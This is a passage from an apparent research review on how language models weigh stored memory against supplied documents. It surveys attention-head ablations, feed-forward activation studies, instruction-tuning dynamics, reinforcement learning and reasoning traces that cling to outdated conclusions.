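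In other experiments, models gave the remembered answer largely because attention heads suppressed the answer in the text. Ortu and colleagues gave models 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads in its last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favoring the true answer over the false one. Both attended to the false word and lowered its logit, and neither did much to raise the logit of the true one. Removing both heads cut the share of remembered answers from 4.1% to 0.7%, while multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same increase in attention for three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

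If such heads respond the same way to true text, a model could locate "cholera" in the passage and then lower that word's score, as in the invented example above. Telling the model to read more carefully might not help, since paying more attention to the word could make the heads suppress it more.

Models in these tests also gave the remembered answer more often when the two candidates were similar words. For very similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered answer almost 45% of the time. This does not necessarily conflict with *ClashEval*, where models resisted implausible answers more. Ortu and colleagues measured how alike two words are in ordinary usage, not how believable an answer is, and "malaria" and "cholera" could easily score as similar on that measure.

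### The order in which information arrives

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed components and blocked connections to find out when each part of the prompt matters. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on prompts that gave a false capital before asking for the true one. Removing feed-forward layers changed the answer's probability most in the early part of the network. Attention mattered most in the middle and late parts, where it moved information to the last position.

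Blocking attention from the last position to selected words showed in more detail the order in which information reaches that position. It first received what the question asks for, then which country the question concerns. In later layers, it drew the remembered capital mainly from the country's name and the false capital from the text. When the model was about to answer from memory, blocking its attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the text made that answer less likely. This supports a causal account in which two flows of information meet late in the network.

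In one variation, Jin and colleagues put the remembered capital and a false one into the same prompt, in separate sentences. GPT-2 XL chose the remembered one 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the text instead of drawing it from the country's name. A stored preference may therefore work partly by influencing which word the model copies. That could explain the Beyoncé answer in the Super Bowl example, though Jin and colleagues' text stated the remembered answer as a fact and the Super Bowl passage did not.

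To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used path patching, a stricter form of activation patching that isolates one head at a time:

1. They ran the original prompt and saved the output of every head.
2. They replaced the capital in the text with a placeholder for an unknown word, ran the prompt again and saved every head's output.
3. They returned to the original prompt, held all heads at their saved outputs except one, and gave that head its output from the altered run.

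The change in the final scores showed how much the head contributed. Across eight models, removing heads that opposed memory raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that opposed the text raised the average share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. These are large causal effects, but Jin and colleagues measured them on the same kind of capital-city prompt they had used to choose the heads.

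### Heads that change roles

A head that promotes the remembered answer in one prompt may promote the text's answer in another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, the same kind of false claim either as one sentence or within a coherent passage. They removed heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the probability of the text's answer. The table shows the four heads with the largest effect on the one-sentence prompts.

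| Head (layer, number) | One sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the context was one sentence, removing any of the four heads made the text's answer more likely, so all four had been lowering its probability. When the context was a passage, the last two had been raising it. The paper labels all four "context heads", but a head whose removal makes the text's answer more likely fits the usual description of a memory head. Under either label, the last two heads reversed their effect when the context changed from a sentence to a passage.

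The effects of removing whole layers were no more consistent. None of Gemma's 26 layers made the remembered answer more likely when removed in all three situations (no conflict, a one-sentence conflict and a passage). Removing attention and feed-forward layers separately did have this effect for six attention layers and one feed-forward layer.

The effects of removing individual heads also did not add up. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of those ten removals raised it when done alone. A later head's input includes what earlier heads have added, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

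Li and colleagues show how this could happen in a two-layer model with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Training includes recalling a stored answer and copying a word that followed an earlier cue. In the simplified mathematics, the second head learns to do both. When both tasks appear in one prompt, it recalls the stored answer if

e^(C₁) × C₃ < e^(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise copies the word. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the stored fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then adds the copied word and the stored answer. Suppose C₁ is 2, C₃ is 1, C₂ is 1.5 and C₄ is 1.5. The two sides are 7.4 and 6.7, so the head copies. If C₂ rises to 1.7, the right-hand side becomes 8.2 and the same head answers from memory.

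Removing the first layer's head has a similar effect, because the second head can no longer find the word to copy and recalls the fact instead. If someone classified the second head as a context head and removed it too, they would remove the source of the remembered answer.

The proof covers only this toy model, but it makes the measured reversals less surprising. Jeripity Venkata describes memory heads and context heads as mainly but not exclusively serving one function, which fits the evidence better than a fixed division. Some heads do have a stable effect, and Li and colleagues' own steering method selects heads that act in the same direction across all the kinds of conflict they tested.

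### How much depends on the prompt and the model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the iPhone experiments. They found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original paper described all of them as facts the model had learned. After they filtered the prompts again, the main findings held for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

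The findings carried over poorly to Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favoured the text and only weak signs of specialisation elsewhere. Switching off that head raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%, as did amplifying the two strongest memory heads. About half of the final logit for each answer appeared abruptly in the last layer. The logit lens may have missed computation in earlier layers, or the computation may be spread over more heads.

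Even in GPT-2 small, changing the prompt could increase remembered answers as much as changing the two heads. The original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, which encourages copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, remembered answers rose from 5% to 50% with no intervention. Changing the two heads had raised them to 46% with the original wording.

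The result also depended on subject matter. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of those product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. The intervention on GPT-2's two heads made remembered answers dominant in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. In the other categories, the false answer still won most of the time.

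Another reason to be careful when comparing a sentence with a passage is that unrelated text alone can change a model's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between a false capital and the question, the share of answers Pythia-2.8B took from the text rose from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. The role reversals in Gemma might therefore come partly from the passage's length and the distance between claim and question, not only from its more persuasive content. Repeating the head removals with unrelated filler would separate the effects of length and distance from those of content.

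### Feed-forward layers and real wrong answers

The experiments on heads mostly start with a correct memory and a false text. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which the memory is wrong and the passage is right. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question five times without a passage and kept the questions for which at least three answers agreed. GPT-4o and a second model then judged whether the majority answer contradicted the passage. This left several thousand conflicts from the six question sets that Kortukov and colleagues used.

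For each feed-forward layer, Huang and colleagues calculated an activation ratio, the share of its units with a positive activation:

activation ratio = active units ÷ all units in the layer

They averaged the ratio over the tokens of each answer. In most layers, it hardly differed between answers that contradicted the passage and answers that agreed with it. Between about 60% and 85% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 19 to 27 of a 32-layer model, it was higher for the contradicting answers. The pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B.

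This finding is correlational, and the labels make it hard to interpret. The paper calls the contradictory answers "unfaithful" based on what the model answered without a passage, so a question keeps the label even if the model corrects itself after reading. Given the passage, the model produced the right answer for 63.4% of these questions on average and repeated its old answer for only 10.9%. The activation gap therefore separates wrong memories from right ones more clearly than it separates failed corrections from successful ones. Questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder or about rarer subjects, which could affect activation.

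The 10.9% rate is well above the rates Kortukov and colleagues found for three other open models. Keeping only consistent answers probably explains part of the difference. When the model had given the old answer in one of five closed-book attempts, it repeated that answer only 3% of the time after reading the passage, and the share rose as the closed-book answers became more consistent.

Huang and colleagues also multiplied the activations in the selected layers by numbers from 0 to 1.25 and measured how likely the model was to produce the contradictory answers. Lower multipliers made those answers less likely. This shows that the layers contribute to producing them, but not that the layers are specific to false memories. The appendix contradicts itself about answers that agreed with the passage. One paragraph reports that suppressing the layers made these answers more likely, and another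 reports that it made them slightly less likely. If suppression makes both kinds of answer less likely, the layers may simply help the model write fluent answers.

These layers evidently do much more than store the facts that a document might correct. A version of the model trained with them switched off solved 10% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 64% when they were switched back on.

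The best causal evidence comes from cases where the model had made a real mistake and was given a correct passage. Switching off eight layers, without further training, reduced the rate at which it repeated its old answer from 10.9% to 6.3%. A comparison with randomly chosen layers suggests the choice of layers matters, but only slightly. After further training, the model repeated its old answer 6.2% of the time with the selected layers off, 7.2% with random layers off and 7.0% with all layers on.

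### From false capitals to real corrections

Some of the findings on false prompts probably apply to real errors, because "malaria" could reach the last position by the same route as "Warsaw", and a head that copies "London" from a false sentence could also copy "cholera" from a true one. The broad sequence is probably the same for false prompts and real errors, with the network adding associations early and the two answers competing late.

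The strengths of the remembered and the read answer are less likely to carry over to mistaken memories. Most of these experiments use only facts that a model already answers correctly, such as capitals. A mistaken memory may be a vague link, like the one between the young Tesla and malaria, or a popular misconception. A multiplier tuned on facts like Warsaw being the capital of Poland could be too strong for the vague link and too weak for the misconception.

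False text may also trigger responses that true text does not. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that statements matching a model's knowledge and statements contradicting it produce separate clusters of hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, a measure of the distance between the clusters rose unevenly from 0.32 in layer 2 to 0.66 in layer 32. Irrelevant text blurred the boundary. The paper treats the separation as an internal sign of conflict, but it created the contradictory statements by changing facts the model had learned, so the separation might instead reflect that those statements are false or unusual. Testing the same boundary on true statements that contradict wrong memories would distinguish these explanations.

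Real passages also require more than copying. In nearly all of the head experiments, the answer is one word that appears in the prompt, so the model only has to find and copy it. A model can misread a health page without any memory head being involved.

A more direct test would start with questions that a model answers wrongly even when given a correct passage. Researchers could reword each passage until the model answers correctly, keeping the true information the same. The model's stored mistake would also be the same in both runs. Copying the output of one head or layer at a time from the successful run into the failed one would show which components can correct the answer. Repeating this with passages of different lengths would show whether the same components matter each time. The test would also distinguish models that never carry the right word to the last position from models that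 do so and then suppress it.

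## How training teaches a model to prefer its memory

Training teaches a model to read a passage mainly through examples that the model can't answer from memory. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss. For each word of the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. The loss is the same whether the model read the word in a passage or remembered it. Suppose a training example contains a passage about France and asks for the capital. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 without the passage, its loss is 0.11, so reading the passage can lower the loss by at most 0.11. If the question is about an invented person's birthplace and the model gives the right city a probability of 0.01 without the passage, the loss is 4.61, and learning to copy the city from the passage removes nearly all of it.

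### Repeated facts and inconsistent text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. To find out which properties of that text matter, Kim, Kim and colleagues (*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, 2025) trained small eight-layer transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people. During training they tested whether a model could recall a person's details, whether it could read the details of a person it had never seen, and whether it followed its memory or an altered paragraph when the two conflicted.

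When each person's details appeared only once in a document, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt. In another version, each document described three people twice, in different words and in shuffled order. A model can predict the first mention of a birthplace only from memory, but it can copy the second. These models learned to read from the prompt first and to recall later. Unlike recall, copying works for any name without the model having to store each fact. *How do language models learn facts?* also found that models go through a plateau before they learn precise facts, and that the attention circuits that support recall form during this plateau.

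Models trained on this clean, repeated text followed the prompt when it contradicted a remembered fact, even one they were highly confident of. Kim and colleagues then, with a probability of 1%, replaced details in each document's leading paragraph with random ones. The models still followed the prompt early in training, but shifted to memory as their recall improved. A model that copies from such text is right at most about 99% of the time, so once its memory is more accurate than that, relying on memory gives a lower loss.

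This shift also made the models worse at reading. By the end of training, they could read the details of unseen people only 31.5% of the time. The figure was 84.0% when a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in real text, presumably because reading remained useful for the rare people. Those models preferred memory for the most frequent 5% of people and the text for the least frequent 5%. Jeripity Venkata likewise found stronger resistance for famous subjects. The pattern also depended on the 1% of errors. Without them, the models mostly followed the text, however confident they were.

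Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Pythia-6.9B learned to take answers from the text before it learned to recall them, and it moved from preferring the text to preferring memory. Larger models ended training with a stronger preference for memory. This evidence is correlational, because nobody varied Pythia's training text. The remembered facts in these tests were true, so the tests did not cover misconceptions.

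### The rise and fall during instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that models' reliance on supplied text first rose and then fell during instruction tuning, even though many of the training examples include a text to summarise or answer questions about.

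The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on texts that contradicted well-known facts. In one passage, the capital of Afghanistan had moved from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the model passed if it answered "Herat". Other tests used altered biographies of 500 real people or required the model to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

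In their main example, Llama2-7B's reliance on the text rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. When they tuned the model on TULU, its reliance on the text in the set with the Afghanistan passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Meanwhile, its average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving. On the quotation test, reliance peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Reliance also declined when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the supplied text.

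In the headline example, the model lost most of its gain but still finished slightly above where it started. One version of the paper's title says instruction tuning "can worsen" context reliance. The version Goyal and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 says instruction tuning "may not actually improve" it, which fits this example better.

### The gradient argument with two examples

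Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose text repeats what the model already knows. A toy dataset of two examples shows how these could reverse the early gain. Example A gives the birthplace of an invented person, and example B gives the capital of France. Let a be the share of attention the model puts on the passage, with the rest on the subject's name, which triggers recall. Each question has one right and one wrong answer. The right answer's lead in logits is

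lead = 3a + M(1 − a)

Here 3 is the strength of the passage and M is the strength of memory, which is 0 for example A and 9 for example B. The probability of a wrong answer, and the push that training exerts on a, are

error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^lead)

push = error × (3 − M)

A positive push raises attention to the passage. The numbers are invented, and both examples share the same value of a.

| Attention on the passage | Push from A | Push from B | Net push |
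|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.06 | −0.002 | +1.06 |
| 50% | +0.55 | −0.01 | +0.53 |
| 99.5% | +0.14 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

When attention to the passage is 20%, the model already answers B almost perfectly from memory, so B has hardly any effect on the update. Its answer to A is close to a guess, so A pushes attention strongly towards the passage. If each update changes a by 0.75 times the net push, the first update raises attention to 99.5%. The model then gets little help from memory on B, and shifting attention back towards memory would reduce B's loss by more than it would increase A's. The second update therefore lowers attention to about 90%.

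The same attention applies when a passage contradicts a fact the model remembers as well as B. The model gives the passage's answer only if 3a is greater than 9(1 − a), so more than 75% of its attention must go to the passage. If that attention kept falling, the model would eventually return to the remembered answer.

With very small updates, however, the toy model's attention would rise to about 92% and stay there. Goyal and colleagues' proof also covers only the first two updates of a one-layer transformer, at a suitable learning rate. It explains why a rise can turn into a decline, but not why the decline in real models is so long or large.

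Two of their other results could help prolong the decline. Adding examples that have no passage and only require recall increases attention to the subject. The model also starts to store the answers to examples like A during training. If A's memory strength also reached 9, both examples would push attention away from the passage at every level. But a decline that begins within the first pass starts before the model has seen any example twice, so memorising the training examples is unlikely to trigger it.

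Llama's average attention to the supplied text rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, as the theory predicts. Goyal and colleagues don't treat this as causal evidence, because information from the text also spreads to other positions in a deep network.

### Removing examples the model can answer from memory

The filtering experiments are better evidence about the cause, because they change the training data directly. The table lists the results for Llama2-7B.

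| Training data | Did reliance on the text fall after its early rise? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without the 5% of examples that name countries or capitals | Yes |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a text, about 30% | Yes |
| SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer | Yes |
| Alpaca without the 25% easiest to answer when the text is hidden | Barely |
| SQuAD without the 25% easiest to answer when the passage is hidden | No |

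Goyal and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row to check whether tuning had simply taught the model the facts that the test contradicts. On a test about capitals, the decline remained after they removed the related examples. The next two rows show that a shortage of examples with supplied text doesn't fully explain the decline either.

The last two rows are based on how well the model predicted each reference answer with the text hidden. This measurement also identifies answers whose early words make the rest easier to predict. During training, the model sees the correct answer up to the word it is predicting. If an example names a country and asks for its top five goalscorers, the model can infer the country from the first player without using the text.

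These two results support the explanation well, but removing a quarter of the data removes easy examples in general as well as redundant ones. The filtered Alpaca model also scored lower on the standard tests. The published comparison uses only the full dataset and the examples with text, so a model trained on a random 75% of the examples would have been a useful control.

### Before and after tuning

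Kim and colleagues appear to contradict this work, because they found that instruction tuning greatly increased reliance on the text. They compared two models before and after tuning on a version of TULU. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which each model gave the remembered answer or the one in the text.

| Model | Remembered, before | Remembered, after | Text, before | Text, after |
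|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 77.7 |
| Olmo-7B | 55.1 | 21.4 | 38.9 | 71.6 |

Both findings can be true, because comparing only the start and end of training would miss a peak in between. The gains here are much larger than Llama's net gain of five points, perhaps because the models, facts and prompts differ. The most plausible reading is that instruction tuning usually makes a model use supplied text more than it did after pretraining, but that continued training on redundant examples undoes some of the improvement.

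The content of the tuning data also affects how much a model relies on memory. Using invented biographies, Kim and colleagues reduced a model's preference for memory by tuning it on consistent text, and increased that preference by tuning it on text with errors. Each change took only 500 tuning steps on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with supplied text attended more to that text and relied less on memory.

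*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that instructions that depend on a supplied text were rare in all three tuning datasets it examined. The paper suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's words less weight. It found this loss of context-awareness when prompts used the chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns. The effect may not be general, since Llama-3.1-8B made better use of correct pages in the HealthContradict re-run, which used the chat format.

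Developers have a reason to keep training examples that don't depend on a supplied text. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that do depend on one made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

### General and medical models

The table compares the three pairs of general and medical models in HealthContradict. It gives the medical model's accuracy minus the general model's, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Zhang and colleagues.

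| General model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −4.5 | +19.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +10.9 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.5 | +21.1 | +23.0 |

Further training does not always make a model rely more on memory, since all three medical models did better than their original versions when given a correct document. Better medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy without a document changed little. The medical version of Qwen scored slightly below the original on three standard medical question sets.

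Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps models use correct documents and resist incorrect ones. The Qwen pair supports only the first claim. Incorrect documents misled its medical version more often, which suggests that it had learned to follow documents whether or not they were correct. Even Meditron3-8B, the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, lost most of its resistance to incorrect pages in the re-run.

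The two models in each pair share their earlier training, so the extra training is a likely cause of the difference. The comparison can't separate the effects of the medical subject matter, the format of the instructions and the share of examples with passages, all of which could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues also list the general Qwen model without the "Instruct" label they use for models tuned to follow instructions, so some of the medical version's gain may come from learning to follow instructions.

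A controlled test would tune copies of one general model on medical and non-medical examples, with and without passages, for the same number of steps. Testing checkpoints saved during tuning would also show whether medical tuning has an early peak like the one Goyal and colleagues found.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer's score with those of the others in its group:

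advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a passage corrects a model's false memory. Three of four answers use the passage and score 1, while the fourth repeats the false memory and scores 0. The correct answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training discourages the model from repeating the false memory. If memory and passage agree and all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Such redundant examples should therefore do less harm here than in instruction tuning, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

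Training can also teach a model to trust retrieved text too much, because answers that use a retrieved passage usually score higher. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes this bias, but its results are mixed. On questions with deliberately false passages, GRPO raised accuracy to 19.7%, from 8.1% with an ordinary prompt. The training data mixed good and bad passages, which probably taught the model that a passage can be wrong.

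The paper's own method, Knowledgeable-R1, also trains the model to give its closed-book answer when a passage is present, if that answer scores well. It reached 37.3% on the same questions. The method can shrink the penalty for a poor remembered answer to as little as 1% of its normal size, which is meant to keep memory available as a fallback but could also protect false memories. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passages are correct, but an overall score could hide a higher OR on the questions the model first got wrong.

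Preference optimisation trains a model to favour one answer over another. One version, Context-DPO, rewards answers that follow the supplied text. When *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* tested it on questions with altered passages, the share of answers that exactly matched the text rose from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed for Qwen3-8B, at 63.9% compared with 64.2%.

This evidence doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning makes over-reliance more or less common. The conflict tests used false passages, and neither paper reports how often a model kept a wrong closed-book answer before and after training.

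## When written reasoning defends the old answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the trace is added to the input for the next token, so an early conclusion remains there just as a retrieved passage does. The final answer can therefore draw on the weights, the supplied documents and the model's own earlier conclusions.

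Suppose a model that links Tesla with malaria writes "malaria" in its reasoning before it runs the search that finds the passage about cholera. The stored link and the written conclusion then both make the wrong answer more likely.

Facts in a trace do affect the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off, using simple factual questions and no documents. Reasoning made it more likely that at least one of several attempts was right. Most of that gain remained when the researchers copied a short list of facts from the trace into a new prompt and switched the reasoning off. But the final answer was more likely to be wrong when the trace contained invented facts.

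### When the evidence changes after the reasoning

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested what a model does when a finished reasoning trace contradicts the evidence in the prompt. The outdated conclusions came from an earlier version of a document, not from training. The researchers created the conflicts in three steps.

1. They took a question with its supporting paragraphs and made a second version of the paragraphs with a different answer. One edit changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. Another model checked that each version led to its own answer.
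2. The tested model reasoned about each version separately, which produced two traces with different conclusions.
3. They paired each version of the evidence with each trace. Two of the four pairings agree and two conflict.

The researchers then had the model answer in one of two ways. In continuation, the prompt contained the question and the current evidence. The researchers placed the old trace in the model's thinking section, closed that section and had the model answer immediately. In a separate call, they sent a new request containing the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order, with reasoning switched off. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the current evidence when the trace contradicted that evidence. The questions in the HotpotQA and MuSiQue datasets require facts from more than one paragraph.

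| Model | HotpotQA: continuation | HotpotQA: separate call | MuSiQue: continuation | MuSiQue: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

Under continuation, the tested models repeated the old conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. Larger models did only a little better. Among the Qwen3 models on HotpotQA, answers followed the evidence 8.7% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 21.4% of the time with 32 billion.

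Much of the difference between the two methods comes from the order of the text. When the separate call put the trace after the evidence, the rate at which models followed the evidence on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 points for Gemma, 31.3 for Qwen and only 7.2 for gpt-oss. The thinking section or the instructions must therefore matter more for gpt-oss. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning did not make models rely on it more.

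Most of a reasoning trace's influence on the answer comes from its last line. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole trace. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph and left all the evidence in the prompt. Between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on model size.

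Continuation is a harsh test because the model can't reason again after the evidence changes. When Qwen3-14B did reason again, with the old trace presented as notes that might be outdated, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts on HotpotQA. When it was instead told to check the old trace before answering, the figure was only 12.9%. A search agent usually reasons again after each search, so its situation is closer to the case where Qwen3-14B reasoned again.

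Memory probably contributed too. In half of the conflicts, the old trace contained the original answer, which the model might also have known from training. In the other half, it contained the invented one. Models followed the trace more often when it contained the original answer, although some edited passages may still have implied that answer. But they followed the trace in most conflicts in both halves, so a written conclusion can override a document without support from memory.

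Better evidence also helps more if the model receives it before writing its reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly when irrelevant paragraphs surrounded the evidence throughout. Removing those paragraphs just before the final answer raised the score to 39.5%, and removing them before the model started to reason raised it to 47.0%.

New information can also arrive while a model is still reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted corrections into reasoning traces on mathematics and programming problems. One correction changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1. A model quoted the correction, then went back and forth between it and the original problem. When corrections arrived 30% of the way through the reasoning, the researchers used GPT-5 to classify the resulting errors and attributed about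 80% of them to this kind of doubt about the correction. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late.

The system prompt had told the models to expect corrections, so their doubts were mostly unhelpful. But these were doubts about which part of the prompt to believe, not signs of a remembered answer. This behaviour varied a good deal between models, and gpt-oss showed very little of it.

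### Recognising counter-evidence without revising the answer

A model can recognise that new evidence counts against its conclusion and still repeat the conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measured this with made-up words such as "Kitylu", so that models could not have learned the answers in training. An item in this style might state that Kitylus normally glow and that a certain object is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that the object glows, then withdraw that conclusion if an update describes an exception.

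After each update, the model answered whether the conclusion still held, then whether the update had strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. In the key cases, the model had just answered "yes" and the update defeated the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of these updates as weakening, but only 20.3% of its answers about whether the conclusion still held were right. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

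Some of this gap may come from the wording. In ordinary usage, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so a model could answer both "weakened" and "yes" without contradicting itself. Under the test's formal rules, however, the same evidence was decisive. GPT-5-mini was almost equally accurate with supporting and opposing updates in a second kind of task, where objects inherit properties from their categories.

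The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the update first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on weakening updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy without reasoning fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. These models apparently needed to consider the conclusion before they could label the update reliably, so a correct label given after the answer is weak evidence that the model understood the update when it answered.

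In the first kind of task, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on supporting updates than on opposing ones when it answered without written reasoning. Written reasoning cut that gap to under one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but its gap was about as large as Qwen3-32B's without reasoning.

### Similar reasons for opposite answers

A reasoning trace that lists the right facts doesn't guarantee an answer that follows from them. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight model set-ups a false claim about each of 200 subjects. In one condition, after the model had answered, the user presented the claim as a source and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

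One false claim described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. In both conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar. When the claim came from the user's source, Claude partly accepted it by suggesting that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. When told to use its own knowledge, it rejected the claim. It rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times.

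In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers under these two conditions. After phrases such as "the document says" were removed, its two explanations had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the two answers agreed and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions.

This measure mainly captures shared subject matter, so two texts about Seki would score highly even if their logic differed. The instructions also changed between the conditions, and they may have determined the answer without changing what the model recalled. Unlike the other models' explanations, GPT-4o's changed noticeably when its answer did, though it had only 12 such pairs. It tended to cite specific facts when the user presented the claim as a source, and to write that it lacked specific knowledge when told to rely on its own knowledge.

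The models' stated confidence was slightly more informative. For obscure subjects, models gave somewhat higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but prior knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. So a user could not reliably judge from either the argument or the rating whether the model had good grounds for its answer. Because the documents were always false, the study also doesn't show how models explain rejecting a true one.

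Sometimes the answer contradicts the trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a user asking Qwen3-32B "Are you sure?" after it answered a multiple-choice question correctly. In its trace, the model worked through the question again and concluded C, but it then answered D.

### New facts treated as fiction

In some traces, models explicitly dismiss new information as not real. Researchers have measured this most systematically with knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer without a document in the prompt.

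Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B in several ways. In one case, the edited model recalled the inserted claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, but its reasoning trace then described this as "fictional", and the model returned to what it had learned before. The claim was indeed false, as many test edits are. Another edit made Swedish the official language of Japan.

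Whether reasoning helped depended on how plausible the edits were. After training on final answers alone, the model correctly answered 89.0% of questions that relied on implausible edits when it replied at once, but 43.6% when it reasoned first. On questions that combined several realistic changes, such as new company heads, reasoning raised its score from 71.9% to 99.0%.

Factors other than plausibility also mattered. After editing with AlphaEdit, a method that directly alters selected weights, Qwen3-32B recalled 96.5% of the realistic facts when it answered immediately, but only 17.5% when it reasoned first. This kind of edit may change the answer to a particular question without changing the related memories that a longer reasoning trace draws on.

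Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, counted how often a model states a new fact and then denies it. They began an unedited Qwen2.5-7B's reply with a false answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and let the model continue. It contradicted that answer in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also explained why the fact had changed, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower, the rate fell to 6.6%.

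The first figure overstates the problem, because a model with no evidence that the tower has moved should correct the statement. Some prompts also mentioned both the old and the new answer, which made a contradiction more likely. The second figure fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models accept coherent passages more readily than passages in which only the answer has been swapped. It also suggests that a page explaining why a fact changed would correct a model more often than one that only states the new fact.

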